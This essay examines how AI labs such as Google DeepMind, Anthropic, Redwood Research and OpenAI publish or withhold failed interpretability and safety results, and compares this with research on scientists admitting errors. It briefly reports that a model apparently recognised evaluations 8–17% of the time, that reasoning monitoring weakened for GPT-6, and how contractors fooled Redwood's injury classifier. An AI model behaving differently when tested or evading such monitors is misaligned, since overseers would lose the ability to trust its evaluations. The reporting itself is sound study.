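Alexander wrote in a September 2026 guide to interpretability that SAE researchers had their first big breakthrough in 2023 and tens of millions of dollars followed, but that by 2024–2025 everyone was "confused and miserable". By his account, methods that had worked on very simple models failed on real ones, different teams got different results from the same model, and latents turned out to be much vaguer than their labels. He added that SAEs "generally failed to outperform simpler methods" when researchers tried to use them for practical work such as lie detection.

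Alexander never mentions Google DeepMind, so he doesn't credit the team for its candour or blame it for its investment. His readers learn that the method disappointed people, but not that one of its main developers said so. He might have written the same thing if DeepMind had not published its results, because outside researchers had published similar ones and he gives several other reasons for the disappointment.

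He thinks SAEs are still good enough for some everyday jobs and that the field is becoming exciting again, but he wouldn't rely on any of its current tools to make AI safe. He uses the Mythos card to show why. When Anthropic suppressed latents for security risks and unsafe code, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it also used those concepts to recognise what it shouldn't do.

Alexander gives linear probes slightly too much credit. He writes that Anthropic used one to find that Mythos knew it was being tested between 8% and 17% of the time. Those figures match the card, but Anthropic got them mainly from the English descriptions of the model's activations, and it found the linear probe noisy.

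He also describes a recent argument over whether mechanistic interpretability could replace the written reasoning that people use to monitor GPT-6. Critics had accused OpenAI of weakening that reasoning. Some commentators suggested interpretability as a substitute, but experts in the field told them it wasn't good enough yet.

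## What have other developers published about their own failures, and what have they held back?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a failure fifteen months before it stepped back from SAEs. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of five forum posts, describes the team's mostly unsuccessful attempt to work out how a language model recalls facts. Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research have also published disappointing results. Press reports suggest which kinds of bad news the big companies prefer not to publish.

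### A failure before SAEs

The DeepMind team studied how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, retrieves the sport an athlete plays. Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model should continue with "basketball". The team used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" is enough to determine the sport, so the model has to combine the two names to look up the athlete. The researchers expected this knowledge to be spread over many neurons (the individual units of the network), each of which also has other functions. Nobody had a reliable way to analyze such a mechanism, and the team hoped to find one by studying a simple case.

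They began by removing the parts of the model that weren't needed for the task. In what remained, two early layers combine the parts of an athlete's name, and the next five convert the name into a form from which a linear probe can read the sport. This reduced model was right 86% of the time on a filtered set of athletes, but they couldn't explain how the five layers convert the name.

The team considered a simple explanation in which single neurons detect a full name and output the sport directly. But the signals reaching those neurons for Michael Jordan already differed from what the signals for Michael Smith and Keith Jordan would predict, so earlier neurons must have done some of the combining. The team also considered a scheme in which the first few layers give each name an arbitrary code and later layers look it up. An arbitrary code contains no information about the sport, so a probe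 tested on new athletes should do no better than chance until the lookup. But the probe's accuracy improved throughout the layers that should have been producing the codes. This ruled out the strong version of the idea, while a weaker version, in which it is partly true, was very hard to prove or disprove.

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had "essentially given up" after the equivalent of six or seven months of one person's full-time work. In hindsight, they didn't find the failure very surprising. They reasoned that knowing Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help you work out that George Brett played baseball, so there is no pattern to exploit and no reason to expect training to produce a tidy mechanism. They counted the failure as meaningful evidence against ever reverse-engineering a whole model, but didn't become much more pessimistic about whether interpretability is useful for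 safety.

In December 2023, the team also wrote that the goal of mechanistic interpretability was to be useful for downstream tasks. It then spent much of 2024 improving SAEs by other measures, which it later called a tactical error. A critic could cite the 2023 statement to argue that the error was avoidable.

For future work, they advised leaving the lookup layers unexplained and studying what a model's activations represent, "using tools like probing and sparse autoencoders". They hadn't yet tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) themselves. Their next failure was with SAEs, which performed worse than a probing baseline.

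The series drew little response. On the LessWrong author page of János Kramár, who worked on both projects, its last four posts have between 10 and 25 points each and four comments in total, while the SAE post has 113 points and 15 comments. A commenter on the opening post called it great work and said that most of their remaining hope for ambitious interpretability lay in uses that don't require an understanding of factual recall. One of the authors later described the results as "fairly negative" but useful for his own subsequent research, and found it hard to say whether they had influenced anyone he didn't manage or mentor. In another retrospective comment, someone who admitted to being biased said that few people had built on the work and that it had taken much longer than it should have. Hendrycks and Hiscott didn't include the work in their list of disappointing techniques, though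 they could have.

### Small failures in batches

Labs rarely publish lists of approaches that failed. The Google DeepMind team's first progress update, in 2024, comes fairly close. It mixed promising first steps with negative results and attempts to replicate other people's findings. The team modelled it on the monthly updates from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, which collect results too small for a paper.

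Several of the disappointments concerned Anthropic's suggestions. When researchers train an SAE, some latents stop responding to anything. A common remedy, resampling, resets these dead latents. Anthropic's team had proposed "ghost grads", an extra term in the training objective meant to revive them. DeepMind's researchers found that ghost grads did worse than resampling, but became competitive once the extra term was multiplied by the fraction of latents that were dead. They still saw no compelling reason to switch. They also tried some of the ideas from Anthropic's next update and adopted only one, a change to a setting of the training algorithm.

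Other failures were entirely DeepMind's. The team wanted to test SAEs on small artificial models whose contents it already knew. It had trouble building one kind of model in the form it needed, and another kind was too simple to be informative about language models. This was a serious setback because a suitable model would have let the team check directly whether an SAE had found the right concepts.

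DeepMind's researchers told readers that the update was closer to an informal talk among colleagues than to finished work on which the team would stake its reputation. This is a sensible way to make small failures publishable. The team loses very little if a result turns out to be wrong, although readers also have less reason to give it credit if a result is right.

LessWrong readers liked the format. The full update has 80 points on Kramár's page and the summary has 73, compared with 63 and 55 for the posts announcing two of the team's new SAE designs. The March 2025 post about the team's retreat has the highest score of the ten posts shown. So readers did not punish the team for bad news in their votes. But they hardly noticed the factual-recall series, so failure alone didn't attract them. The popular posts dealt with SAEs when many readers were working on them or considering it. A moderator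 had also featured the March post, and people who read about the SAE designs in papers may never have voted on the forum.

### Anthropic's mixed result

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues investigated whether a classifier that used SAE latents could beat an ordinary linear probe at recognising harmful prompts about biological weapons. DeepMind studied much the same question in its harmful-intent experiment. The Bricken and Marcus note appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the Anthropic interpretability team's research site, on 16 October 2024, five months before DeepMind's.

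The researchers trained both kinds of classifier on artificially generated prompts. On most of the generated test sets, latents did about as well as the original activations or slightly better, as long as the classifier could use each latent's strongest response anywhere in the prompt. The latents' advantage was largest when the researchers translated a test set into other languages and encodings, where the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the linear probe had 0.90. DeepMind's team had hoped for this kind of out-of-distribution advantage but didn't find it.

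On the human test set, however, the linear probe did slightly better when the researchers used an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They weren't sure why the methods ranked differently on this set, but suspected that some of their classifiers had overfit to the generated prompts. If the human set was closest to what a real detector would encounter, this small loss matters more than the wins on generated data.

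Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce. If the SAE had captured everything relevant to the task, these leftovers should have been useless, but they worked about as well as the latents or the original activations. The researchers called this potentially surprising and did not investigate further. They suggested a harmless explanation, that their training method makes latents respond too weakly, so a faint copy of each one may remain in the leftovers. DeepMind's later test on reconstructed activations also suggested that SAEs discard useful information.

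Bricken and colleagues, who had promoted SAEs, conceded that many of the expected benefits of SAE latents "have not yet been realized". They called the original activations a "strong baseline" that might be the better choice where performance mattered more than the particular benefits of latents. But they still thought latents were especially good at exposing accidental patterns in labelled data, and had found one in their own training set. They didn't propose giving up on SAEs or name a successor.

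The note was also easy to overlook. On Anthropic's main website, *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers* is a short notice with a link to the research, which Anthropic asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Someone who read only the notice wouldn't know whether SAEs had done better or worse than the alternatives. The most consequential response came a few months later, when Kantamneni and colleagues criticized the note's positive claim for relying on weak baselines. The reservations Anthropic's researchers had expressed did not prevent that criticism.

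### Redwood takes back its first account

Redwood Research's admission was more personal because it concerned how Redwood had described its own work. As a non-profit, Redwood had no AI product to protect, but it depended on funders and on its reputation among safety researchers.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a classifier to filter the output of a model that continues stories. It was meant to block every continuation in which somebody gets hurt, as a stand-in for the catastrophes that a powerful AI system must never cause. The researchers used adversarial training, which meant having people search for texts that fooled the classifier and then retraining it on those texts. Some of these people had a software tool to help them rewrite a text until it got past the classifier.

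Redwood Research announced the results in an upbeat post. It reported that the training had made the classifier more robust against three kinds of attacker, and compared the project to work that future safety engineers will need to do. It also reported that contractors with the tool could find a failure in the original classifier every 13 minutes, for about $8, and put this at around 1,000 times cheaper than the alternative. A reader objected that the comparison was unfair, since people looking for failures without the tool would also find them far more often than chance. Redwood agreed. When it directly compared contractors with and without the tool, those with it were about twice as fast.

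In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler (dmz on LessWrong) published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He wrote that the team had fallen well short of its goal, a system that never produced text containing an injury as far as anyone could tell. The classifier still failed on randomly chosen text, and adversarial training hadn't lowered that failure rate. Later checks made the results look worse. With the cutoff set at a 50% chance of harm, the classifier passed more than 99% of a validation set of tool-assisted rewrites, although people had labelled 79% of similar rewrites in its training data as harmful. It had evidently learned little from its roughly 6,000 adversarial examples. One colleague spent about 40 minutes writing a passage with an obvious, gruesome death, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

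Ziegler admitted that the tone of the original announcement was "too positive" and said the team regretted giving a misleading impression of what it had achieved. Redwood added a notice to the top of the announcement so new readers would see the correction first.

But Ziegler didn't accept that adversarial training itself had failed, because the team's mistakes could explain the result. Contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases, so the classifier had little practice with blatant ones. The team had updated it only once while collecting examples with the final version of the tool. The classifier might also have learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of the injuries. Redwood planned to continue with adversarial training on simpler tasks that a computer could check. A commenter asked why the team would stop when it had so many ideas for fixing the problems. Ziegler answered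 that fixing them would basically mean starting again, and that the team would learn more quickly from simpler tasks.

The post earned 143 points, and one reader thought Redwood was now being unfair to itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reviewed the post about a year later. He praised Redwood for not insisting on framing its research positively, and said that it seemed to have learned a great deal from the episode and "hasn't made any similar errors since then". Habryka therefore connected the admission to the reliability of later work, which nobody did in the comments on DeepMind's SAE post. But this is one person's opinion, and he already had a friendly relationship with the team, having given feedback on the post before it came out. He may also have judged the later work on its merits rather than on the admission.

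Redwood was also accused of wasting effort. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, which many AI safety funders read, later compared its output with its funding of about $20 million. They thought the adversarial-training project had taken on an unusually hard version of the problem, and that the team might have realised this if it had read more of the existing research or consulted specialists. Nate Thomas, of Redwood, replied that about a third of the money was for running Constellation, a shared workspace, and that most of Redwood's expected value came from the possibility that it would get more research value per dollar in future than it had so far. Another commenter guessed that perhaps 100 papers had already tried something similar, but was glad Redwood had looked into it. The critics also discussed staff departures and changes of direction, so they would have had much to criticise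 even without Ziegler's post.

### Replacements, earlier critics and venues

| Case | Replacement announced? | Had outsiders already found the flaw? | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (Nanda and colleagues) | Yes, probes and SAEs | No, earlier studies hadn't examined these neurons | Forum |
| First progress update (Google DeepMind) | No, the team mostly kept its existing methods | No, and DeepMind itself was the outsider for Anthropic's ideas | Forum |
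| SAE classifiers (Bricken and colleagues) | No | Not this one, though linear probes had a good record | Research site, with a notice on the company's |
| Injury classifier (dmz) | Partly, the same method on simpler tasks | Partly, a reader had disputed one comparison | Forum |
| DeepMind's SAE retreat | Yes, linear probes | Yes | Forum, with a link to the team's blog |

All five reports appeared in informal venues, where researchers can publish quickly and include unresolved questions. The people most likely to read them already know how uncertain such work is, and a company's customers are unlikely to come across them. None of these labs made a similar admission in a press release, so it is difficult to say how one would be received.

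Having a replacement for the failed approach doesn't seem to have affected the reception much. DeepMind's team had one for its factual recall work and few people paid attention, whereas Redwood was only moving to an easier version of the same problem and won a lot of praise. Prior warnings may matter more. Critics of both DeepMind's SAE retreat and Redwood's project said the researchers should have known better, and could point to earlier work. Both projects had also attracted more publicity beforehand, which could explain the criticism just as well.

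None of these failures affected a product in use. OpenAI was in a more awkward position in September 2026, when it said that monitoring written reasoning had become less effective for GPT-6 Astra. In Alexander's account, critics blamed the company for the decline. They objected to how it had treated a safeguard, and a candid report could not answer that complaint.

### Results too dull to publish

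Researchers also leave out negative results without any pressure from management. In the opening post on factual recall, Nanda and colleagues said they had studied much simpler artificial networks and found them no easier to interpret. They referred readers to a later post, but two commenters couldn't find the experiments there. According to one of the commenters, the researchers explained in private that they had run several such experiments and left them out because the results were "uniformly negative".

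They had disclosed their conclusion and were already writing about a failure, so embarrassment seems an unlikely reason for not writing up these experiments. They presumably thought the experiments had too little to offer to justify the time. But without a write-up, other researchers couldn't check the experiments or learn which variations had already failed.

### What DeepMind's scientists said they couldn't publish

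On 1 April 2025, six days after DeepMind's SAE post, the Financial Times reported that the company had become much stricter about publishing research. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. They said the company had toughened its vetting and added bureaucracy to protect its lead.

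Google DeepMind had begun holding some papers for six months and requiring researchers to get several approvals before publishing, Investing.com reported in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models such as GPT-4. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests.

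The restrictions covered more than results that were bad for Google. Researchers said the company had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind did so because it didn't want to seem "hostile". If a company expects its rivals to retaliate, it has a reason to withhold research on their faults as well as its own.

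DeepMind's SAE post avoided all these problems. The team had experimented on Gemma 2, a model that Google gives away, and hadn't compared Gemini with anything. The method that did badly was a research tool, not something Google sold. The post also didn't expose a fault in any competitor's products. It is also unclear whether the new rules applied to informal posts. So the fact that DeepMind allowed this post is weak evidence that it would allow a negative result that could drive customers away, such as a finding that a safety measure in Gemini didn't work.

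Publication restrictions can also drive researchers away. One anonymous scientist told the Financial Times that not being allowed to publish is "a career killer for a researcher", and ITdaily notes that the restrictions were a direct reason for some people to leave. A company that wants to keep such people has some incentive to let them publish commercially harmless results, including negative ones. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind's decision marked the end of an era of openness. Her company makes AI tools for scientists, so it benefits when other people's research is freely available.

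### OpenAI and research on jobs

In December 2025, WIRED reported a similar conflict at OpenAI over research on the economic effects of AI. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), economist Tom Cunningham had left the company in September, frustrated by limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and working as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. At least one other member of the economic research team had left. People who spoke anonymously to WIRED said the company had become more cautious about work on the downsides of AI, such as job losses, and preferred to promote good news. One example was a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

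Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the concerns in an internal message. He didn't think the company should avoid hard subjects, but he argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world as well as researching it, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes. That could be a reason to publish a worrying finding with a plan for dealing with it, or to hold the finding back until there is a plan. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, denied that OpenAI had suppressed research and said that it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist in 2024.

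In April 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of possible job losses, *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, which covers 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs and identifies some that face a risk of automation. OpenAI also stresses that AI can do many of a job's tasks without eliminating the job, and that early evidence doesn't show a simple pattern of displacement. The company filed the analysis under "Global Affairs" on its website rather than under research, which is at least consistent with Cunningham's complaint about advocacy. Two months later, OpenAI announced a programme to support outside economists, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses*. Independent researchers could make OpenAI's evidence more believable if they are free to publish what they find. Neither initiative settles whether the company had blocked earlier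 work.

Anthropic's experience suggests why a company might hesitate to publish bad news. Its chief executive, Amodei, has often warned that AI could automate a large share of office work. According to eWeek, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, responded by accusing Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would suit it. Sacks evidently didn't take the warnings as a sign of honesty.

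These companies seem to have worried about commercial and political harm. DeepMind's scientists described fears of helping competitors, comparing poorly with them and provoking them. OpenAI was apparently concerned that research on job losses would turn people against the technology. None of these accounts describes a company suppressing evidence that one of its safety methods had failed. The same managers might well be nervous about such evidence, particularly if it concerned a method they had cited when releasing a product, but that is a guess based on how they reportedly treated other subjects.

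### Safety reports that arrived late

Companies can also damage their reputations by publishing nothing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the card was still missing and that this seemed to break promises Google had made to the American government and international bodies. OpenAI had released its Deep Research model weeks before publishing the safety report. Meta published one for Llama 4, but critics found it short and lacking in detail.

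Criticism of Google continued for months. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 British lawmakers accused the company in August of breaking its safety pledges. They objected to the delay, regardless of whether the report contained anything alarming.

They could object because Google had promised a report and everyone could see the model was already out. Labs have made no comparable promise about failed research. If a team spends a year on a safety method that doesn't work and never mentions it, outsiders have no missed deadline to complain about and usually can't know the experiments took place.

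## What happens to scientists and firms that admit error in other fields?

Scientists in other fields also keep quiet about most of their failures, and fear for their reputation is only one reason. Rohrer and colleagues asked people who had privately lost confidence in one of their findings why they hadn't said so in public. The most common answer, given by 68%, was that they weren't sure enough. Nearly half (46%) thought the finding had attracted too little attention to need a correction, 33% worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings, and 25% had nowhere suitable to publish. Only 24% worried about how others would see the admission. Some may have been reluctant to give that reason, but the answers suggest that scientists would stay silent about many failures even if admitting them carried no stigma.

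The same team invited psychologists to publish statements about their own mistakes. The idea came from Dana Carney, a psychologist who had announced that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had once reported. Public comment on the project was overwhelmingly positive, and its website had about 4,700 page views, but the team received only 13 statements. In the team's survey alone, about 12% of the 316 respondents, or roughly 38 people, had a case that met the project's strict conditions.

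The statements revealed things that readers could hardly have discovered. In seven of them, researchers admitted to some form of p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the ones that support the hypothesis. Christopher Chabris, for example, tried different rules for discarding unusual data in a study of chess masters and chose an uncommon one that gave the result he expected. AI labs have the same kind of private knowledge about their experiments, so their admissions could be just as informative.

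### How people say they would judge an admission

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, tested whether scientists are right to worry about their reputations. They gave 281 published scientists, most of them psychologists, one of four versions of a story. In every version, an independent lab fails to reproduce a published finding, then changes the method and fails again. Half of the participants imagined that the finding was their own, and the rest that it was another scientist's. The original scientist then either admits on social media that they were probably wrong or insists that the effect is real.

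Participants rated the damage to the scientist's reputation on 15 questions, from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more damage. When they judged somebody else, the average was 2.09 after an admission and 2.38 after a denial. This difference explains about 6% of the variation in ratings. The gap was wider on questions about the original study, such as whether the scientist had used questionable methods (2.04 against 2.55). Admitting the mistake barely affected whether participants would want to work with the scientist.

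The questions most relevant to a credibility gain were about the scientist's other work. Scores were 2.05 after an admission and 2.27 after a denial, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants who imagined themselves in the story tended to expect the opposite, that an admission would make others more suspicious of their other work.

Participants also expected more damage to their own reputation (2.87 on average) than they said they would inflict on someone else's (2.24). Fetterman and Sassenberg concluded that scientists overestimate the reputational damage from a failed replication. They may be right, but people who judged another scientist were reporting their own views, and may have understated the damage because most people like to see themselves as fair. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, a later paper, treats the result as clear evidence only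 that researchers are worried, and adds that other studies suggest they may have good reason to be.

The experiment's main weakness is that no participants read about a scientist who said nothing, so it can't show whether admitting a mistake improves a reputation or denying one damages it. Many participants also came through Twitter, where scientists may have been unusually keen on replication, and no participant was judging a real colleague.

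Ebersole, Axt and Nosek surveyed 4,786 American adults for *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (2016). Respondents first learned only that "Researcher X" had found and published an interesting result. They rated X's ability, X's ethics and the chance that the result was true, then rated all three again after each of several accounts of what might have happened next. The table gives the change from the first rating in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's ratings vary.

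| What happened next | Ability | Ethics | Truth of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another researcher replicated the result | +0.27 | +0.28 | +0.57 |
| X failed to replicate it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 | Fell |
| X failed to replicate it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 | Fell |
| X moved on to other questions without following it up | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.24 |

Publishing a failure improved respondents' opinion of the researcher but lowered their opinion of the finding. It raised the researcher's perceived ability about as much as a successful replication by someone else did, and raised their perceived ethics more. Respondents gave the lowest ratings to the researcher who published a result and moved on, which is the closest of these cases to a lab that quietly drops a method.

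X could also recover after another researcher reported the failure. Ratings of X's ability and ethics rose above their starting point if X agreed that the original result might be wrong or ran a new study to find out why the results differed. They fell if X criticised the replication. Lawyers call revealing a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can "stealing thunder". Ebersole and colleagues didn't set out to test this tactic, but in their survey a good response could raise X's ratings even when someone else had reported the failure first.

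These effects are small to moderate, and the method may have exaggerated them. The same people rated X after an honest response and after a dishonest one, which made the contrast hard to miss. They also knew nothing about X's earlier record or motives. The results were similar among 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers, although the researchers were more forgiving of colleagues who moved on. Neither of these smaller samples was representative.

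Respondents also compared a scientist whose results were boring but certain with one whose results were exciting but uncertain. Far more researchers thought the first was the better and more ethical scientist, but by similarly wide margins they expected the second to find it easier to get a job, keep it and become celebrated. Colleagues can therefore admire a scientist who isn't rewarded for it. The same could happen to an AI safety team that reports its failures, if people praise the report but funders and managers prefer exciting claims.

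### Admission compared with silence

Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, studied the general public instead of scientists. In their first experiment, 337 German-speaking volunteers read an invented interview with a psychologist, Dr Romberg. He said either that he now doubted one of his old studies or that it had no weaknesses. He then said he would adopt none, some or many of the reforms being discussed in psychology, such as publishing data and registering study plans in advance.

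Volunteers rated Dr Romberg's integrity and goodwill 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a six-point scale when he was self-critical. But his self-criticism had no significant effect on how competent he seemed or how far people expected to believe his future research. Whether he accepted the reforms mattered much more. The credibility of his future research averaged less than 3 when he rejected them and more than 4 when he accepted them. It made no difference whether he promised some reforms or many.

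The researchers recruited 400 volunteers for their second experiment and kept 365 after exclusions. They added a version of the interview in which the scientist, now called Dr Kugler, expressed neither doubt nor certainty about his old findings.

| Average rating out of 6 | Denied any doubt | Said neither | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and goodwill | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
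| Credibility of future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

The scientist who denied any doubt did significantly worse on every measure. The one who expressed doubt did not differ significantly from the one who neither expressed nor denied it. According to the paper's subtitle, self-criticism increases trustworthiness and credibility, but this is true only in comparison with a scientist who calls his findings definite.

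Promising to adopt reforms again raised a scientist's credibility rating. It was 4.31 for a scientist who promised, 3.76 for one who hadn't decided and 3.46 for one who refused.

Both samples were volunteers from mailing lists and social networks. Following preset rules, the researchers excluded 184 of the 521 people who completed the first experiment, most of them for misunderstanding what Dr Romberg said. The second sample was four-fifths women and mostly students. Dr Kugler's self-criticism was also very mild, since he said only that his findings were preliminary. Altenmüller and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a science blogger admitted the specific mistake of overgeneralising some results. Readers thought the blogger was more honest but less expert.

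In one study, people trusted psychology less after hearing about its proposed reforms. The reasons aren't clear, though people may have been surprised that the reforms weren't already normal practice. The result raises the possibility that a scientist who admits to problems could gain trust personally while the field loses some.

Ebersole and colleagues did find a benefit over silence. Their respondents first rated X without knowing of any failure, as an audience would if a researcher kept a failure private. Publishing the failure raised X's ratings above that level. The two results may differ because X did more to earn credit by running and publishing a new study, whereas Dr Kugler only expressed doubts in an interview. People who rate several versions of a story may also notice honesty more than people who read only one. The evidence that admission is better than silence therefore comes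 from a single survey, and the benefit may depend on the researcher doing some work as well as confessing.

### What happened to real scientists' citations

Citations are a crude measure of reputation because scientists cite work for many reasons, including to criticise it. But they reflect actual behaviour, unlike the surveys, in which people said what they would think.

*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined retractions indexed in the Web of Science, a large database of scientific papers. Authors had reported the problem themselves in 312 of the 1,423 cases. The study tested whether a retraction harms an author's earlier papers that nobody has found anything wrong with. Its sample was about 45,000 earlier papers by 1,737 authors with one retraction each.

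They matched these papers with others from the same field and year that had collected citations at nearly the same rate before the retraction. Five or more years after a retraction that the authors hadn't reported themselves, their earlier papers were getting an average of 12.5% fewer citations a year than the matched papers, or seven for every eight. In the first two years, the loss was 4.7%. The loss on each earlier paper was small, but the average author had about 26 of them, and together those papers lost 2.36 citations a year, almost as many as the retracted paper itself (2.88).

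When authors had reported their own error, their earlier papers showed no significant loss of citations. The retracted papers eventually lost more than 80% of their citations, and the loss was equally large whether or not the authors had reported the error. So other scientists stopped using the false result in either case, but they kept using the earlier work of authors who had admitted their error.

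This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants scientists to admit mistakes, but readers may have forgiven the type of error rather than rewarded the confession. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported errors may be more innocent or easier to explain. Someone who has invented data is presumably much less likely to report it than someone who has found a bug in their code. The citation figures can't separate the two explanations.

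Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, compared retractions for misconduct with retractions for honest mistakes. After a retraction, citations to a scientist's earlier papers fell by an average of 10% compared with those of similar scientists who had no retraction. They think this happened because colleagues concluded that the scientist's work had been mediocre all along. Eminent scientists suffered more than less distinguished ones when the retraction was for misconduct, but there was no sign of this difference after an honest mistake. The type of error therefore matters, at least for well-known scientists, which strengthens the alternative explanation of Lu and colleagues' result.

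A 2025 study, *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations*, found no significant loss of citations for scholars accused of scientific misconduct, either to their retracted papers or to their others. This seems to contradict both papers, but the study's estimates were too imprecise to be good evidence against a penalty. The unretracted papers lost an estimated 1.8 citations a year each, and even a loss of that size could have been due to chance. The study therefore could not have detected a loss as small as the one Lu and colleagues found, which averaged 0.09 citations a year for each earlier paper.

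A retraction is also unusually severe. According to *Self-correction in science*, it cuts a paper's citations by more than half in the following years, whereas a failed replication has a much weaker effect, if any. Scientists often keep citing findings that others have failed to reproduce.

### What drug companies do when a rival fails

Companies have to worry about competitors as well as colleagues. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied how drug companies react when a rival abandons a drug it has been testing. He used records of clinical development projects from 1997 to 2014 and focused on drugs in phase II trials, which are usually the first major test of whether a drug works.

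A rival's failure leaves a company a larger share of the market, but if the rival's drug worked in a similar way, the same problem may affect both. Suppose a company's drug has a 30% chance of success, would earn $300 million if it succeeded, and needs another $50 million of spending. Continuing is worth $40 million on average (30% of $300 million, minus the $50 million). Then a rival's drug for the same disease fails, and the company's likely earnings if its drug succeeds rise to $400 million. If the rival's drug worked in a completely different way, the chance of success is still 30% and continuing is worth $70 million. If the two drugs were similar, the chance might fall to 10%, and continuing would lose $10 million on average despite the larger market.

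Krieger compared how often companies dropped their drug projects with and without news that a rival drug had failed, adjusting for each project's stage of development. Across all failures, the news had a negligible effect. But companies were 23% more likely to drop a project after the failure of a rival drug that used the same technology, and more than twice as likely if that drug was also for the same disease. The failure of a drug that used a different technology had no effect on average, even when the drug was competing for the same patients.

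Two similar drugs can fail independently because both were based on the same bad idea, which can look as if one company had learned from the other. Krieger ran several checks on projects less likely to have ended for reasons of their own, and still found the effect. He estimated that learning from rivals' failures had redirected more than $2 billion of research spending.

His results don't measure the reputation of the company whose drug failed. They show only that its rivals took the failure seriously as information about their own projects, which they could do whatever they thought of the company's scientists.

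### Applying these findings to AI labs

None of these studies is about an AI company, and the retraction studies are the hardest to apply to one because publishing a negative result adds a true claim rather than withdrawing a false one. DeepMind's team retracted no earlier paper and faced no accusation of bad work that an early confession could have softened. So the finding that authors who report their own errors avoid a penalty doesn't imply that a lab will be rewarded for publishing a negative result.

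Citations would also be a misleading way to measure the effect on a lab. In the retraction studies, authors' earlier papers lost citations because people trusted the authors less. If researchers stop citing DeepMind's earlier papers on SAE architectures, the most likely reason is that they have lost interest in SAEs, possibly because they believed DeepMind's latest report.

The closest scientific equivalent to DeepMind's post is a researcher publishing a failure to replicate their own work. The survey by Ebersole and colleagues included this case, and its results predict higher ratings for the researchers and lower ones for the method. The comments on DeepMind's post fit that prediction fairly well, but this is weak evidence because most of the commenters already knew the team, whereas the survey's respondents were judging an imaginary person they knew nothing about.

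The evidence that denial damages reputations is stronger. In the second experiment by Altenmüller and colleagues, volunteers put less trust in a scientist who denied any doubt than in one who expressed neither doubt nor certainty. Respondents to the survey by Ebersole and colleagues thought less of a researcher who criticised a failed replication. A lab that insisted its method worked after outsiders had shown otherwise would probably suffer similar damage.

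 This matters only once the failure is public, though, and a lab can usually keep it private.

By March 2025, DeepMind was somewhere between these two situations. Outsiders had already published evidence against SAEs, so silence would not have hidden the method's problems, but nobody was pressing the team to announce that it was changing direction. The team might well have lost some respect if it had kept defending SAEs as strongly as before. Quietly moving on would probably have done its reputation very little harm, because researchers are fairly tolerant of colleagues who do that.

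The finding about reform is promising for labs, because they can easily say what they will do differently. In its December essay, for example, DeepMind's team committed to trying simple methods first and testing its work on objective tasks. Altenmüller and colleagues' volunteers responded far more strongly to commitments to reform than to self-criticism. But the volunteers heard a single promise from a scientist they had just met. Other AI researchers can watch for years to see whether a team keeps its word, so any credit will probably depend on whether it does.

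The surveys are a less reliable guide when commercial interests are involved. The imaginary scientists had no employer, and the people judging them had nothing to lose from the mistake. Ebersole and colleagues noted that a conflict of interest could change how people judge a dispute over a replication, but they didn't test this. Customers who learned that a product's safeguard had failed might appreciate the company's honesty and still switch to another model. DeepMind's post didn't test this either.

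Labs also have opponents, whereas the surveys measured the average opinion of people with no side to take. Fetterman and Sassenberg describe experiments from the 1970s by Robert Cialdini and colleagues that come closer to a real argument. Onlookers thought less of a person who gave in during a brief argument, but the winner thought better of that person. Hendrycks's thanks to Nanda, who had moved some way towards his view, fit this pattern. However, the people in the experiments gave in easily, and onlookers may have more respect for the DeepMind team, which changed its mind after months of work.

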